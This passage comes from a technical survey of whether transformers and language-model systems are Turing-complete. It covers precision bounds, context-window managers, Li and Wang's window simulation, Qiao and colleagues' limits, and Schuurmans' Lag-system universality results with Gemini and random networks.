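| 64-bit | Position 7,875, confused with 7,874 |

Every doubling of the usable tape requires about four more bits of precision, so a tape of a million cells would need about 80 significant bits. The theorem allows this because it permits any constant multiple of the logarithm. But with this requirement, the construction cannot explain how a model that computes in bfloat16 could carry out a long simulation.

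Softmax makes small gaps a bigger problem. If the best score exceeds the next by β, the softmax weights over n positions differ from the hardmax weights by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total. With 65,536 positions, β has to be about 14 to guarantee a total error below 0.1. If the gap is five billionths, the designer would have to multiply the scores by almost three billion to reach that.

### Three values per entry

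Brösamle and Eckstein avoid small gaps by allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the network. They write each position as r binary digits, one per vector entry, with −1 in place of 0. The inner product of two position vectors is then r if they match and at most r − 2 if they do not. For example, positions 60 and 61 differ in one bit, so with seven bits their product is 5, compared with 7 for a match. The gap does not depend on the length of the tape, though it is subject to a standard scaling factor that depends on the width of the attention head. For a context of 65,536 tokens and heads of width 128, multiplying the scores by about 180 makes softmax sharp enough to pick out the match.

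A network that holds only three values needs more layers, because it cannot store an average such as 1/4 and has to find the head position in another way. After every r steps of the machine, the model writes the head position into the scratchpad in binary. Between records, it starts from the last one and adds the later moves one layer at a time. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which also takes a number of layers proportional to r. Without softmax and rounding, the network has 8 + 5r/2 layers, and r grows by one each time the maximum context doubles.

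Small errors remain because softmax always gives some weight to the wrong positions. After each attention layer, a small extra network rounds every entry that is within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that exact value. The flat parts of σ serve the same purpose in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. In Merrill and Sabharwal's design, the number of valid values in the vectors grows with the context, so a network that made this correction would have to grow too.

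With these corrections in place, bfloat16 is precise enough. The strictest requirement comes from attention spread evenly over many positions. If k positions tie for the highest score, each receives a weight of about 1/k, which the format must be able to represent. Rounding changes each weight by less than 1%, which the repair step can correct, but it can't recover a weight that rounds to 0. The smallest positive number that bfloat16 can store at full precision is 2^(−126), so the construction works for contexts of up to 2^126, or about 8.5 × 10^37, tokens. The limit is this high because it depends almost entirely on the format's 8 exponent bits, which set its range, and not on its few significant bits.

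The size of the network sets a much lower limit. Brösamle and Eckstein apply their formulas to a model with the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers. The repair networks double the number of layers for a given r, so r can be at most 16. That allows a context of 65,536 tokens and guarantees a simulation of only about 8,000 steps. A context of 2^126 tokens would need 646 layers by the same formula. The machine's table of rules must also fit into one layer, so a machine with three tapes and ten symbols can have at most 49 states. Brösamle and Eckstein say that more careful design could improve these figures.

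Their binary position labels are also nonstandard, since most current models mark positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer can recover the binary labels from such rotations, though this requires slightly more precision.

A larger T requires more layers, so this construction, like that of Li and colleagues, produces a scaling family. In a variant where the model periodically replaces its scratchpad with a summary, the network's size depends on the tape used rather than on the running time. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that at low precision it is enough for depth and width to grow with the logarithm of the context, but they leave open whether this growth is necessary. In a small Sudoku experiment, more layers helped with long chains, while more precision did not.

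## Whether a single fixed model with a finite window is Turing-complete

Each written step stays in the token sequence for the whole run, so the constructions in the previous section need a context window that grows with the running time of the machine they simulate. Many computations use far less space than time. A search through all settings of 100 switches can take more than 10^30 steps, but it only has to remember the setting it is trying. Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a window proportional to the space is enough, and that neither the number of weights nor the precision has to grow.

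They write WINDOW[s(n)] for the class of languages that transformers of constant size can decide if each new token depends only on the last O(s(n)) tokens. The models may write as many tokens as they need before they answer. For every non-decreasing s(n) that is at least n, so that the input fits into the window,

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

With a polynomially long window, the model can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, including general planning, although it may take exponentially many tokens. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any t-step computation on a multitape Turing machine can be done in space of order √(t log t). A trillion-step computation would then fit in a window of roughly six million tokens, up to a constant factor, but would take far more steps than the original.

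### A window that works as a queue

The shorter half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s tokens, computing one forward pass, adding the new token and deleting the oldest. Since the transformer has constant size, the forward pass also uses space of order s.

For the other half, Li and Wang use a *Post machine*, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step it removes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back. The queue holds the tape as a circle, with the square under the head at the front. Suppose the tape is a, b, c, d and the head is on b, so the queue is b, c, d, a. To write x and move right, the machine removes b and adds x, which gives c, d, a, x. To move back left, it has to pass c, d and a from the front to the back, one at a time, until the queue is x, c, d, a. On a tape of s squares, a left move takes about s steps, so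 t steps of the Turing machine can take on the order of t·s steps of the Post machine.

The transformer that simulates the Post machine has one layer and one attention head. Each token pairs a tape symbol with a machine state. The positional encoding labels the oldest token in the window 2, the newest 1 and all others 0. Hardmax attention selects the token with the highest label, which holds the symbol at the front of the queue. The newest token supplies the state, and the feedforward network looks up the next pair in the machine's table of rules. When the model writes that pair, the window moves forward one token and the oldest token drops out, just as the front symbol leaves the queue. Until the window is full, no token has the label 2, and the model writes padding.

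For a longer tape, the designer moves the label 2 further back and keeps all other parameters the same. If the simulated machine is universal, a single set of weights runs any program in its prompt, as long as the window can hold the machine's tape.

With a window of a million tokens, simulating one left move takes about a million tokens, or nearly three hours at 100 tokens per second. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce this to order s^c tokens per machine step, where s is the number of tape squares and c can be any positive number. Their construction uses several queues instead of one, and attention only has to look back by fixed distances. The window is still of order s, and a smaller c requires more layers or heads. With c = 1/3 and a million squares, a step takes about 100 tokens, ignoring the constant factor.

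### Erasing and summarising

A model can also keep the usual log of steps and periodically erase those it no longer needs, as in PENCIL, a method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025. In Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, PENCIL needs a window of order s and only order t written steps, but its precision grows with log s.

In Brösamle and Eckstein's own version, the model logs the machine's steps for a while, writes a summary of the current tape, state and head positions, and then starts again with only that summary as its context. For example, a machine might use 1,000 squares and run for a million steps, with each square and each step taking one token. If the model wrote a summary after every step, it would write about a billion tokens. If it never wrote one, it would need a window of a million tokens. With a summary after every 1,000 steps, the whole run takes about two million tokens,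 and no segment is longer than about 3,000. In general, the model writes order t + n tokens in segments of order s, although its depth and width still grow with log s.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer model that uses summaries only on Sudoku puzzles whose full solution takes at most 4,096 tokens. The model then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each. They attribute this to the search algorithm, which needs no more memory for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one.

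### One system or a family of systems

All these results assume that some resource grows with the problem. Akhlaghpour objected to such assumptions in a 2024 blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete? A Good Disguise Is All You Need*. Cui and colleagues, who credit the post, made the objection precise by distinguishing scaling families from fixed systems. A *scaling family* uses models with a longer window, higher precision or more layers for longer inputs. A *fixed system* is one model with constant weights, precision and window, and one context manager, the procedure that decides which tokens enter the window at each step. Cui and colleagues argue that only a fixed system matches both the definition of Turing-completeness and the way companies deploy models.

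They compare scaling families to circuit families, which have a separate circuit for each input length. All 14 scaling constructions they list let the window grow with the length of the input or the run, and only two, including Li and Wang's, keep the precision constant. The list includes looped transformers because a longer input needs a wider window even if the loop never lengthens it.

The distinction is useful but coarse. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common. The transformers of Li, Liu and colleagues are families in this strong sense, because their positional encodings contain the circuit. Li and Wang change only the position of one label, by a rule that is the same for every length, which is much closer to giving Turing's clerk more paper. Still, a deployed model's window does not lengthen during a task, so the result for such a model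 depends on what the context manager does when the window is full.

### What the context manager contributes

Cui and colleagues write a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, which turns the N tokens in the window into probabilities for the next token. D is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities, and C is the context manager, which keeps a stored string r. At the start, r is the input. Each step then consists of three operations:

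- C selects the window from the stored string: w = C_w(r).
- The model produces a token: x = D(T(w)).
- C updates the stored string: r becomes C_r(x, r).

T and D together map N tokens to one token, so a finite table could replace them. Only r can grow, so whether the system is a finite automaton, a Turing machine or something in between depends on how C stores r and which parts of r the model can read.

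If C may do anything, including run Python programs, the question is trivial. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict C to simple managers, which can store token strings in structures such as queues, keep a constant amount of other data, and add, remove or shift a constant number of tokens at a time.

**Summarising.** When the window is nearly full, the manager has the model write a short summary, which replaces the tokens in the window, and then feeds in more of the input. The window holds all that remains of what the model has read, and the unread input never changes. The system therefore reads its input once, from left to right, with room for at most N tokens, which makes it a finite automaton. It cannot check whether an input has the form x#x for words x of every length, or whether a binary sum of any length is correct. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries can simulate a Turing machine only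 because the window and summaries grow with the tape.

**Appending to a queue.** The window covers the first N tokens of the stored string. The manager adds the model's new token to the end and deletes the first token. The string never gets longer than the input, so the system can compute at most what a linear-space machine can. A window of two tokens is enough to reach that limit. Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a queue with a fixed rule for two tokens can simulate every linear-space machine, and Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute any such rule. This system can check whether a string has the form x#x.

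If the model may add two tokens for every one the manager removes, the queue can grow and the system becomes Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues only sketch how a model that writes one token at a time could do this, by having the manager run two decoding steps.

How much the system can remember depends on the window's position. A manager that shows the model the newest N tokens and discards the older ones also moves a window along a string, but it leaves the system with only N tokens of memory. Li and Wang's transformer reads the newest tokens in this way, so its window has to hold the whole tape. In the queue of Cui and colleagues, the tokens outside the window are kept until the window reaches them.

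| Context manager | Power with a constant window |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the newest N tokens | At most a finite automaton |
| Summarises | At most a finite automaton |
| Queue, one token in for each token out | Exactly linear space |
| Queue, up to two tokens in for each token out | Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an outside memory | Turing machine |
| Runs Python programs | Turing machine, with any model |

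Cui and colleagues cite the commands that compress a long session in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as examples of summarising. They also note that current systems let models call tools and use outside storage. The finite-automaton bound applies to such a coding tool only while the model cannot save anything outside the window.

### One transformer with an unlimited window

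Qiao and colleagues remove the limit on the window and keep the rest of the transformer, including its positional encoding, fixed for all inputs. The scratchpad can then grow without limit, so the argument from counting configurations does not apply. Their transformers use softmax attention and rotary encoding, which represents positions as rotations and is used in most current models.

The finite-precision theorem covers any task in which each further repetition of part of the input changes the answer, such as adding up 1+1+1+...+1. Rounding to q decimal places turns every rotation angle, and the full circle, into a whole number of units of size 10^(−q). The angles therefore repeat after some number of positions C, which is at most about 6,280 with three decimal places.

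If we insert C more copies of "+1" into a very long sum, each new token has the same content and the same angle as a huge number of existing tokens. If its term in the softmax sum rounds to zero, the token has no effect. If the term is positive, the many identical terms push the softmax sum past the format's largest number, and in Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic all of that head's attention weights then become zero. In both cases the longer input gives the same vectors as the shorter one. The same argument applies in every layer and to every token the model writes afterwards, so the model gives both inputs the same answer, and at least one of those answers is wrong.

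For a model with 60 layers and three decimal places of precision, the proof guarantees a failure only after as many as 380 billion copies of "+1". The theorem settles the question for unbounded inputs, but it cannot explain why a current model gets a long sum wrong.

Unlimited precision removes the repeating angles but leaves another difficulty. In a fixed transformer, attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so softmax can give one position among n at most a constant times 1/n of the weight. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token, other than the last, changes the output scores of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times

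(ln n)^(L−1) / n,

which tends to zero as n grows. They also show that this bound is the best possible, up to the constant.

A fixed transformer of this kind cannot compute parity at every length with a fixed margin between its top two token scores. Flipping one bit of the input changes the correct answer, so the two runs must differ at some token. Before the first such token, the two sequences are identical except for the flipped bit, and in a long string that bit barely changes the model's scores for the next token. The model therefore cannot score one token highest by a fixed margin in the first run and a different token highest by that margin in the second. The same limit applies to arithmetic. The margin matters when the system draws tokens at random, since nearly equal scores lead to frequent errors.

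This limit is also far beyond current input lengths. If the highest attention score exceeds all others by 20, its position keeps more than half of the attention weight until the context reaches about 485 million tokens.

A system that always takes the highest-scoring token needs no margin, so Qiao and colleagues add a theorem about training. The theorem assumes that training draws the weights from a continuous distribution and that each input has few acceptable chains of thought. Pairs of similar inputs with different answers then force the difference between two of the model's output biases into an ever narrower interval, and the trained weights satisfy all these constraints with probability zero.

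Both assumptions limit the result. Real hardware can represent only finitely many weights, so Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that any setting that works could have a positive probability. The result also requires the number of acceptable chains to grow more slowly than about √n, even for tasks such as parity, where changing one token is enough to change the answer. A model that reasons in ordinary prose can phrase a solution in far more ways than that.

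### Why the theorems are compatible

Li and Wang call constant-size transformers Turing-complete, but Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed finite-precision transformer is not. Jiang and colleagues, whose counter machine appeared in the previous section, claim that softmax transformers are Turing-complete. These results hold different things constant.

| Result | What may grow with the input | Attention | Output margin | Outcome |
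|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | Window; the encoding changes with it | Hardmax | Fixed | Simulates every Turing machine |
| Jiang and colleagues | Window and precision | Softmax | No fixed margin required | Simulates every Turing machine |
| Qiao and colleagues, finite precision | Window | Softmax | None required | Fails on arithmetic |
| Qiao and colleagues, unlimited precision | Window | Softmax | Fixed | Fails on arithmetic |

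Li and Wang's encoding marks the far end of the window at any window length, which a rounded rotation cannot do. The marked token scores 1 and every other token scores 0, so the margin stays the same however many tokens there are, and their hardmax attention gives the marked token all the weight.

Jiang and colleagues rely on precision that grows with the length of the run, which lets a network act on ever smaller differences. The theorem about training also doesn't cover a network built by hand, since it concerns only the probability of arriving at suitable weights. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer they designed is Turing-complete given unlimited precision and no further conditions.

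### Agents with a memory outside the model

Qiao and colleagues prove their positive theorem for a system with an external memory. Their *agent* consists of a transformer that decides whether to continue, a transformer that carries out one step, a memory that holds a string, and four simple tools. Both transformers have fixed precision, and one transformer can do both jobs if a marker in the prompt indicates which is required. For every Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent whose output matches the machine's on every input for which the machine halts.

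The string in memory is the machine's tape, with the state written just before the symbol under the head. Suppose part of the string is a [5] b, and the rule for state 5 and symbol b is to write c, enter state 7 and move left. A search tool cuts out this short piece, the transformer turns it into [7] a c, and a replacement tool puts the result back. If the rule moved right instead, the transformer would write a c [7]. The agent needs at most t + 1 rounds for t machine steps. Because the string stores the head's position, the transformer that carries out the steps never has to find it in a long context.

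As stated, the theorem does not quite describe a model with a finite window, because the transformer that decides whether to continue takes the whole memory as input. This looks easy to fix, since the search tool can supply the short piece that contains the state.

Requiring the tools to run in linear time also does not prevent them from doing all the computation. A linear-time tool can carry out a complete Turing machine step on a string, so a loop that calls it repeatedly would need no transformer. Qiao and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because its tools only search, replace, delete and check for the end, and they are the same for every machine, so the transformer has to supply the table of rules.

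Qiao and colleagues also tested a similar arrangement on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Using the language model GLM4.5-air, the agent answered 83.4% correctly, compared with 72.9% for the model alone. At 30 operators, the agent led by 35 percentage points. But the model alone could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could write up to 512 in each of two calls per operator. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of a larger token budget.

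Simulation also takes less computation with an external memory than with a single queue. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Neural Paging*, divide the tape into blocks of B tokens, give each block an address, and fetch the block under the head at every step. Simulating T machine steps then takes order T·B^2 attention operations, however long the tape is. The system has to find blocks by their exact address. Chen and Liu distinguish this from searching for text with a similar meaning, which may return the wrong block.

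B cannot stay constant if the memory is unlimited, because longer addresses take more tokens. This hardly matters in practice, since four tokens from a vocabulary of 2^17 can address 2^68 blocks. In theory, the system can avoid long addresses by using relative instructions such as "next block", or a marker in the memory like the one in Qiao and colleagues' agent.

For ordinary text generation, Chen and Liu calculate that producing N tokens with a window of K takes on the order of N·K^2 operations, compared with N^2 for attention over the whole history. By that count, a window of 100,000 tokens saves work only after ten billion tokens. Systems that store and reuse earlier vectors need on the order of K operations per token, so they save work much sooner. Chen and Liu note that any method with a fixed window saves this work, and that choosing what to keep in the window is the harder problem.

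They tested several rules for this choice on artificial sequences of requests for 64 blocks, with a window that held eight. Discarding the least recently used block led to 1.86 times as many fetches as the best possible choice, which requires knowing all future requests. The tests did not use a language model.

### Physical computers are finite too

One reply to the negative results is that a laptop is also a finite automaton, yet people call its processor a universal machine. Turing defended calling finite computers universal on the grounds that people can add storage as required. His defence suggests testing whether a neural network's memory can grow while its controller stays the same.

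A laptop passes this test because its disk can be enlarged without changing its processor. A model with external memory also passes, provided that its context manager can still reach the added storage, because its weights, precision, window and context manager all stay the same.

The context window is a less clear case. The weights of a transformer with rotary encoding do not set a maximum length, so an operator can run them on a longer sequence. Li and Wang's construction needs one change to the encoding, after which the same weights work at every length. But Qiao and colleagues' theorem shows that with rotary encoding at fixed precision, a longer window eventually stops helping on some tasks. The reply therefore works for a model with an outside memory that can grow, but not for the model alone.

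The practical difference depends on how much the window holds. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 2^17 hold at most 17 million bits, or about 2 MB. The vectors that the model stores for these tokens fill about 246 GB if it has 60 layers and stores 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each per token in each layer. But if the system computes these vectors only from the tokens in the window, they add no further configurations, because the tokens determine them.

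A one-terabyte disk holds about 470,000 times as much as the window. If a task requires keeping 10 MB of random data up to date as changes arrive, the model cannot do it with the window alone, whatever its weights, but read and write access to the disk would give it ample room.

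## Running any program on one set of weights through the prompt

In most of the constructions so far, the weights depend on the program, so running a different Turing machine requires a different network. People who use a language model have one set of weights and change only the prompt, so it matters to them whether a single network is universal. A Turing-complete class of networks always contains a universal one, but this doesn't show what resources a universal network needs or whether any trained model is universal.

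### A transformer that executes its prompt

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head one square, write a bit, halt, or jump to another instruction depending on the bit under a head. The system needs only 23 different tokens, because a jump over k instructions is written as k plus or minus signs instead of a number.

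The following program adds a 1 to the end of a block of 1s on tape A, starting from the leftmost 1.

| Instruction | Tokens in the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AR | Move head A right |
| 1 | A? − @ | If the bit there is 1, go back one instruction |
| 2 | A1 | Write a 1 |
| 3 | # | Halt |

If the tape holds 11 followed by blanks, which count as 0s, the model writes the chain AR, =, −, @, AR, /, A1, #. The sign = records that the condition held and the machine jumped, and / records that the condition failed. At the end of the run, the tape holds 111. The chain logs the executed instructions, and the transformer adds up the moves and jumps in it to compute where the heads are and which instruction comes next, using the same normalisation trick as Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation.

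The input is also part of the log. A simple tokeniser presents it as if the machine had just written it onto tape A, then adds a jump back to the first instruction. The two-bit input 01 takes 24 tokens in this form.

A computation of t steps on a two-tape Turing machine takes on the order of t written tokens. With more tapes, it takes on the order of t log t, because a 1966 method for simulating many tapes with two adds a logarithmic factor. A transformer built for one particular machine needs on the order of t tokens, so using one set of weights for every program adds at most a logarithmic factor, apart from a constant that depends on the program. A two-tape machine with K states becomes 27K + 1 instructions, so with 100 states a single jump can take up to about 2,700 tokens.

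The count is also in Turing machine steps, and an ordinary computer can be much faster than a Turing machine because it fetches any memory address directly. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) says that relying on the earlier Turing machine results adds a quadratic factor of overhead, and reduces this to powers of a logarithm. The transformers that achieve this either grow slowly in width or have additions such as recurrent layers.

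Qiu and colleagues rule out three ways their theorem could have been trivial. The transformer cannot have memorised all computable functions, since there are infinitely many. The prompt cannot list the answers, since it is finite and there are infinitely many inputs. And the procedures that encode the input and extract the output run in linear time, so they cannot compute most functions on their own.

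The construction assumes hardmax attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. As with Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, the difficulty is the size of the constant multiplying that logarithm. By the paper's estimate, the gaps between attention scores shrink as the inverse fifth power of the total length. At 1,000 tokens they are about 10^(−15), close to the precision limit of 64-bit numbers.

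### A language model as the processor

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans connected an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, to the dictionary memory described at the start of this report. He used the combination to simulate U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

The memory holds one prompt for each state. Every prompt starts with the same worked examples of how to evaluate an assignment followed by a condition, and ends with the rule for its state. For state A, the last lines set the result to "next prompt B, write 0, move right", change it to "next prompt A, write 1, move right" if the symbol equals 1, and end with a request for the result.

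Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is on square 42, which holds a 1. The software inserts this 1 into the prompt, so the condition compares 1 with 1. The model returns the second of the two results. The software then stores a 1 in square 42, moves the head to square 43 and loads prompt A again.

| Part | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Stored prompts | The machine's table of rules, and the worked examples |
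| Language model | Compares one bit with 1 and copies out the matching result |
| Parser and memory | Insert the symbol under the head, store the new symbol, add 1 to the head position or subtract 1, fetch the next prompt |

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 cases, but state F acts the same way on both symbols, so 29 prompts cover everything the model can encounter. Schuurmans tested the model on all 29, always decoding the most likely token, and every answer was correct. A longer computation is just a sequence of these same steps, so he did not need to run one to show that the model would get it right.

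The model only has to pick one of two strings already in its prompt, but Schuurmans still calls its behaviour brittle. Some of the other models he tried failed, and he could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" conditions, so the prompts use only "if, then".

### A queue that rewrites itself

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, regard the parser as a weakness of the earlier result because it does some of the computation. They removed the parser, the dictionary and the head counter, leaving a string that the model reads at the front and extends at the back.

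Wang studied such systems in 1963 and called them *Lag systems*. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of its string, finds the rule for them, appends the rule's output to the end, and deletes only the first symbol. The version used here reads two symbols at each step.

A mark on one symbol, written here as an asterisk, can represent the position of a Turing machine's head. To move the mark left, the system repeatedly takes the first symbol and sends it to the back, adding the mark if the next symbol has it and removing the mark if the symbol being moved has it.

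| String | Window | Appended |
|---|---|---|
| a b c* d | a b | a |
| b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| d a b* c | | |

After three steps the mark has moved from c to b, and the string has rotated so that it starts with d.

Moving right is much harder. When a symbol reaches the front, the window shows its right-hand neighbour, but its left-hand neighbour has already gone to the back. A symbol therefore cannot tell that the mark should pass to it from the left. (Li and Wang's simulation avoids this because the newest token is also in its window and supplies the machine's state.)

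The system can move a mark one place right by moving it left almost all the way around the circle. In a string of four symbols, three moves left amount to one move right. But the system needs a way to detect when to stop, and the mark keeps no record of where it started. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with several marks. One stays at the starting point. A fast mark circles the string, and a slow mark moves one place left for each full circle of the fast one. When the slow mark reaches the place just to the right of the starting point, a final signal turns it into the new head position.

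On a string of n symbols, a left move of the simulated machine takes 2n steps and a right move takes n(n − 1)^2 + 3n steps. For n = 1,000, a left move takes 2,000 steps and a right move takes about 998 million. If each step is a call to a language model and the system makes ten calls per second, a right move takes about three years.

### One symbol or two

Every rule in the example deletes one symbol and appends one, so the string's length never changes. Like the fixed-length queue in the previous section, the system can therefore do only what a linear-space machine can. It always either halts or returns to an earlier string and loops forever, so running it long enough shows whether it halts on a given input. This makes it weaker than Turing machines in general, because no procedure can decide whether every Turing machine halts.

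A few rules with two outputs remove the limit. The string ends with a marker that shows where the used part of the tape stops. Suppose the head has just moved onto this marker and the string has rotated to `#* a b`. The rule for the window `#* a` appends a marked blank and then a new marker. Deleting the old marker leaves `a b _* #`, which is one symbol longer because the tape has gained a blank square, with the head on it. The system can do this whenever the head runs off the end, so it can use as much tape as the Turing machine does.

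Ordinary decoding moves the window forward after each output, so it cannot produce this second symbol from the same window as the first. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore let the model write until it produces a stop token, which the software discards before moving the window.

### From 2,027 checks to universality

This method turns U(15,2) into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, 16 of which have two outputs. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, either a machine state or a blank, and one of the marks. Schuurmans and colleagues coded each symbol as a pair of tokens and wrote a system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 consisting of copies of the complete rule table. They then gave the model this prompt followed by each of the 2,027 possible windows in turn, and it returned the right output every time.

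The conclusion that the model is a general-purpose computer rests on five premises:

1. U(15,2) is universal, and the Lag system reproduces its run on any input. Both are mathematical theorems.
2. The system can only ever encounter the 2,027 windows in the table.
3. The model gave the correct output for each of them.
4. The model is deterministic, so it will give the same output whenever the same window comes up again.
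5. The string can grow without limit, and the software always presents the right window and appends the output in the right place.

By induction, the model's string then matches the Lag system's string after every step. Under the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure, this result extends to computation in general.

The third premise is unusually strong for a claim about a trained model. A benchmark tests only a sample of the inputs a model might receive, but this check covers all of them. The argument also depends on the fourth premise more than it may seem to. Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely token, and fixed the random seeds. If each step still had a small chance of error, the 2,027 checks would no longer guarantee a correct run of any length.

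The fifth premise concerns the software, particularly its context manager. Schuurmans and colleagues say that their system uses no computational mechanism beyond decoding, but they admit that this form of decoding "might seem peculiar". A language model learns to predict the token that follows its window, but here the system adds the model's output to the far end of a string that is mostly outside that window.

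### Would a lookup table do as well?

All five premises would still hold if a lookup table with 2,027 entries replaced Gemini. The table gives the right output for every window, it is deterministic, and the same loop can maintain the same string. The result therefore does not distinguish a strong model from a weak one, or even from a lookup table.

Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that 4-gram models can simulate any Turing machine with the same form of decoding. A 4-gram model is one of the simplest kinds of language model, a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it. The part that applies the rules can be tiny, as in Rule 110, because the growing string provides the memory and the loop provides the time.

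The check tests accurate retrieval, which a lookup table does trivially. Gemini had to find the right rule in a long prompt 2,027 times without a mistake, and a less reliable model would have failed.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. They found a system prompt with which Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, applies all of these rules. An automated search produced the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. They then did the same with untrained networks with random weights.

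An untrained network cannot follow a written prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues kept a random network frozen and trained two small networks, one to encode the Lag system's symbols as inputs and one to decode the outputs. Above a certain size, which depended on the design, both attention-based and recurrent networks could apply every rule. This supports the 2024 paper's conjecture that almost every randomly initialised language model is already a universal computer. However, the random weights were drawn independently of the rules, so all the information about the rules must have come from the trained encoder and decoder.

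Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove a similar theorem in *Fixed Universal Transformers*. It applies to transformers that consist only of attention layers, and it lets the designer choose the input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. With probability 1, a sufficiently wide transformer with random weights can then reproduce every smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads. The embedding has to contain a description of the smaller transformer, and it can become very large. With 12 layers of 12 heads each, any method that copies the smaller transformer's attention patterns needs a vector of more than 12^6 (about three million) numbers for each token.

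Lewandowski and colleagues would probably not dispute the triviality objection, since they argue that training adds no computational power. They think it adds *programmability*, which they define as the ease of directing a system's behaviour. A trained model and a random one can run the same programs, but the trained model accepts instructions in English while the random one needs a specially constructed code. The 2024 paper likewise attributes a language model's advantage over an ordinary computer to its interface, which lets users describe a problem without first devising an algorithm. This is a reasonable answer, but giving it means conceding the main point. A strong model differs from a table in how easily people can get useful work out of it, which universality does not measure.

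The 2026 paper goes further and argues that when language models fail at planning or reasoning, the cause must be a failure to find the right prompt, not an inherent computational limit. That does not follow for models as people normally test them, with a limited context window and a limited number of steps. Even without those limits, the successful prompt might have to spell out the whole algorithm. The same reasoning would also attribute a 4-gram table's failures at planning to poor prompting.

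### Learning with fixed weights

A learning algorithm is a program too, so a universal system can learn without any change to its weights. It keeps the numbers that the algorithm adjusts in its scratchpad or recurrent state. Cotter and Conwell made this point about recurrent networks in 1990. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues used gradient descent to find LSTM weights that implement a learning algorithm. With those weights frozen, the LSTMs could learn new functions, such as quadratics, from a series of examples.

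The weighted majority algorithm is a simple example. It combines yes-or-no predictions from several advisers by a weighted vote, then reduces the weight of every adviser who was wrong. Suppose three advisers each start with a weight of 1, and each error halves an adviser's weight. If only the first adviser is right in the first two rounds, the weights become 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so the first adviser now outvotes the other two combined.

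*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that runs this algorithm. Each round is a separate sequence containing the advisers' predictions and the correct answer, and a single vector carries the advisers' weights to the next round. For ten advisers, the sequence has 44 positions and the internal vectors have 76 entries. Both numbers grow with the number of advisers, so a network built for ten advisers can keep updating their weights but cannot handle more advisers.

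Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as learning in which the parameters are frozen and only the hidden states change as the model processes the prompt. In some small cases, researchers have identified the algorithm. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) studies simplified transformers trained to fill in missing entries of a matrix. After pruning, their weights reduced to a two-line update rule, and running that rule reproduced the trained transformer's activations layer by layer. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) links logistic regression to normalized gradient descent, a step-by-step procedure that a transformer can run on the examples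 in its prompt.

In these cases the weights contain the learning algorithm and the prompt supplies only data, whereas the prompt for Qiu and colleagues' transformer would have to contain both. In-context learning is no evidence that a model is universal, because a network that can run one learning algorithm may be unable to run any other program.

Researchers have also studied which functions a prompt can make a fixed network compute or approximate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the theory as underdeveloped. One early construction stored every possible function in the weights, which made the model unrealistically large. The results known at the time also depended on attention and did not apply to recurrent networks. Later in 2024, Petrov and colleagues showed that suitable prompts can also make fixed recurrent networks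 approximate a very broad range of functions.

The prompt can also contain the weights of a second neural network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs a fixed transformer that reads these weights and computes the second network's output. The weights must come from a restricted set, and the number of prompt tokens is at most the sum of the ranks of the weight matrices. Ten matrices of rank 1,000 would therefore take at most 10,000 tokens.

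## From what can be expressed to what is learned and carried out reliably

A transformer built by hand runs its program correctly because its designer chose every weight. For a trained model to do the same, training has to produce weights that carry out the procedure, including on inputs unlike the training examples. The model then has to get every step right for as long as the task lasts.

For regular languages, suitable weights exist but are hard to find by training. Transformers of logarithmic depth can recognise all of these languages without a scratchpad. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that this holds even under the fairly realistic assumptions of softmax attention and low precision, but they concede that transformers are still hard to train on such tasks.

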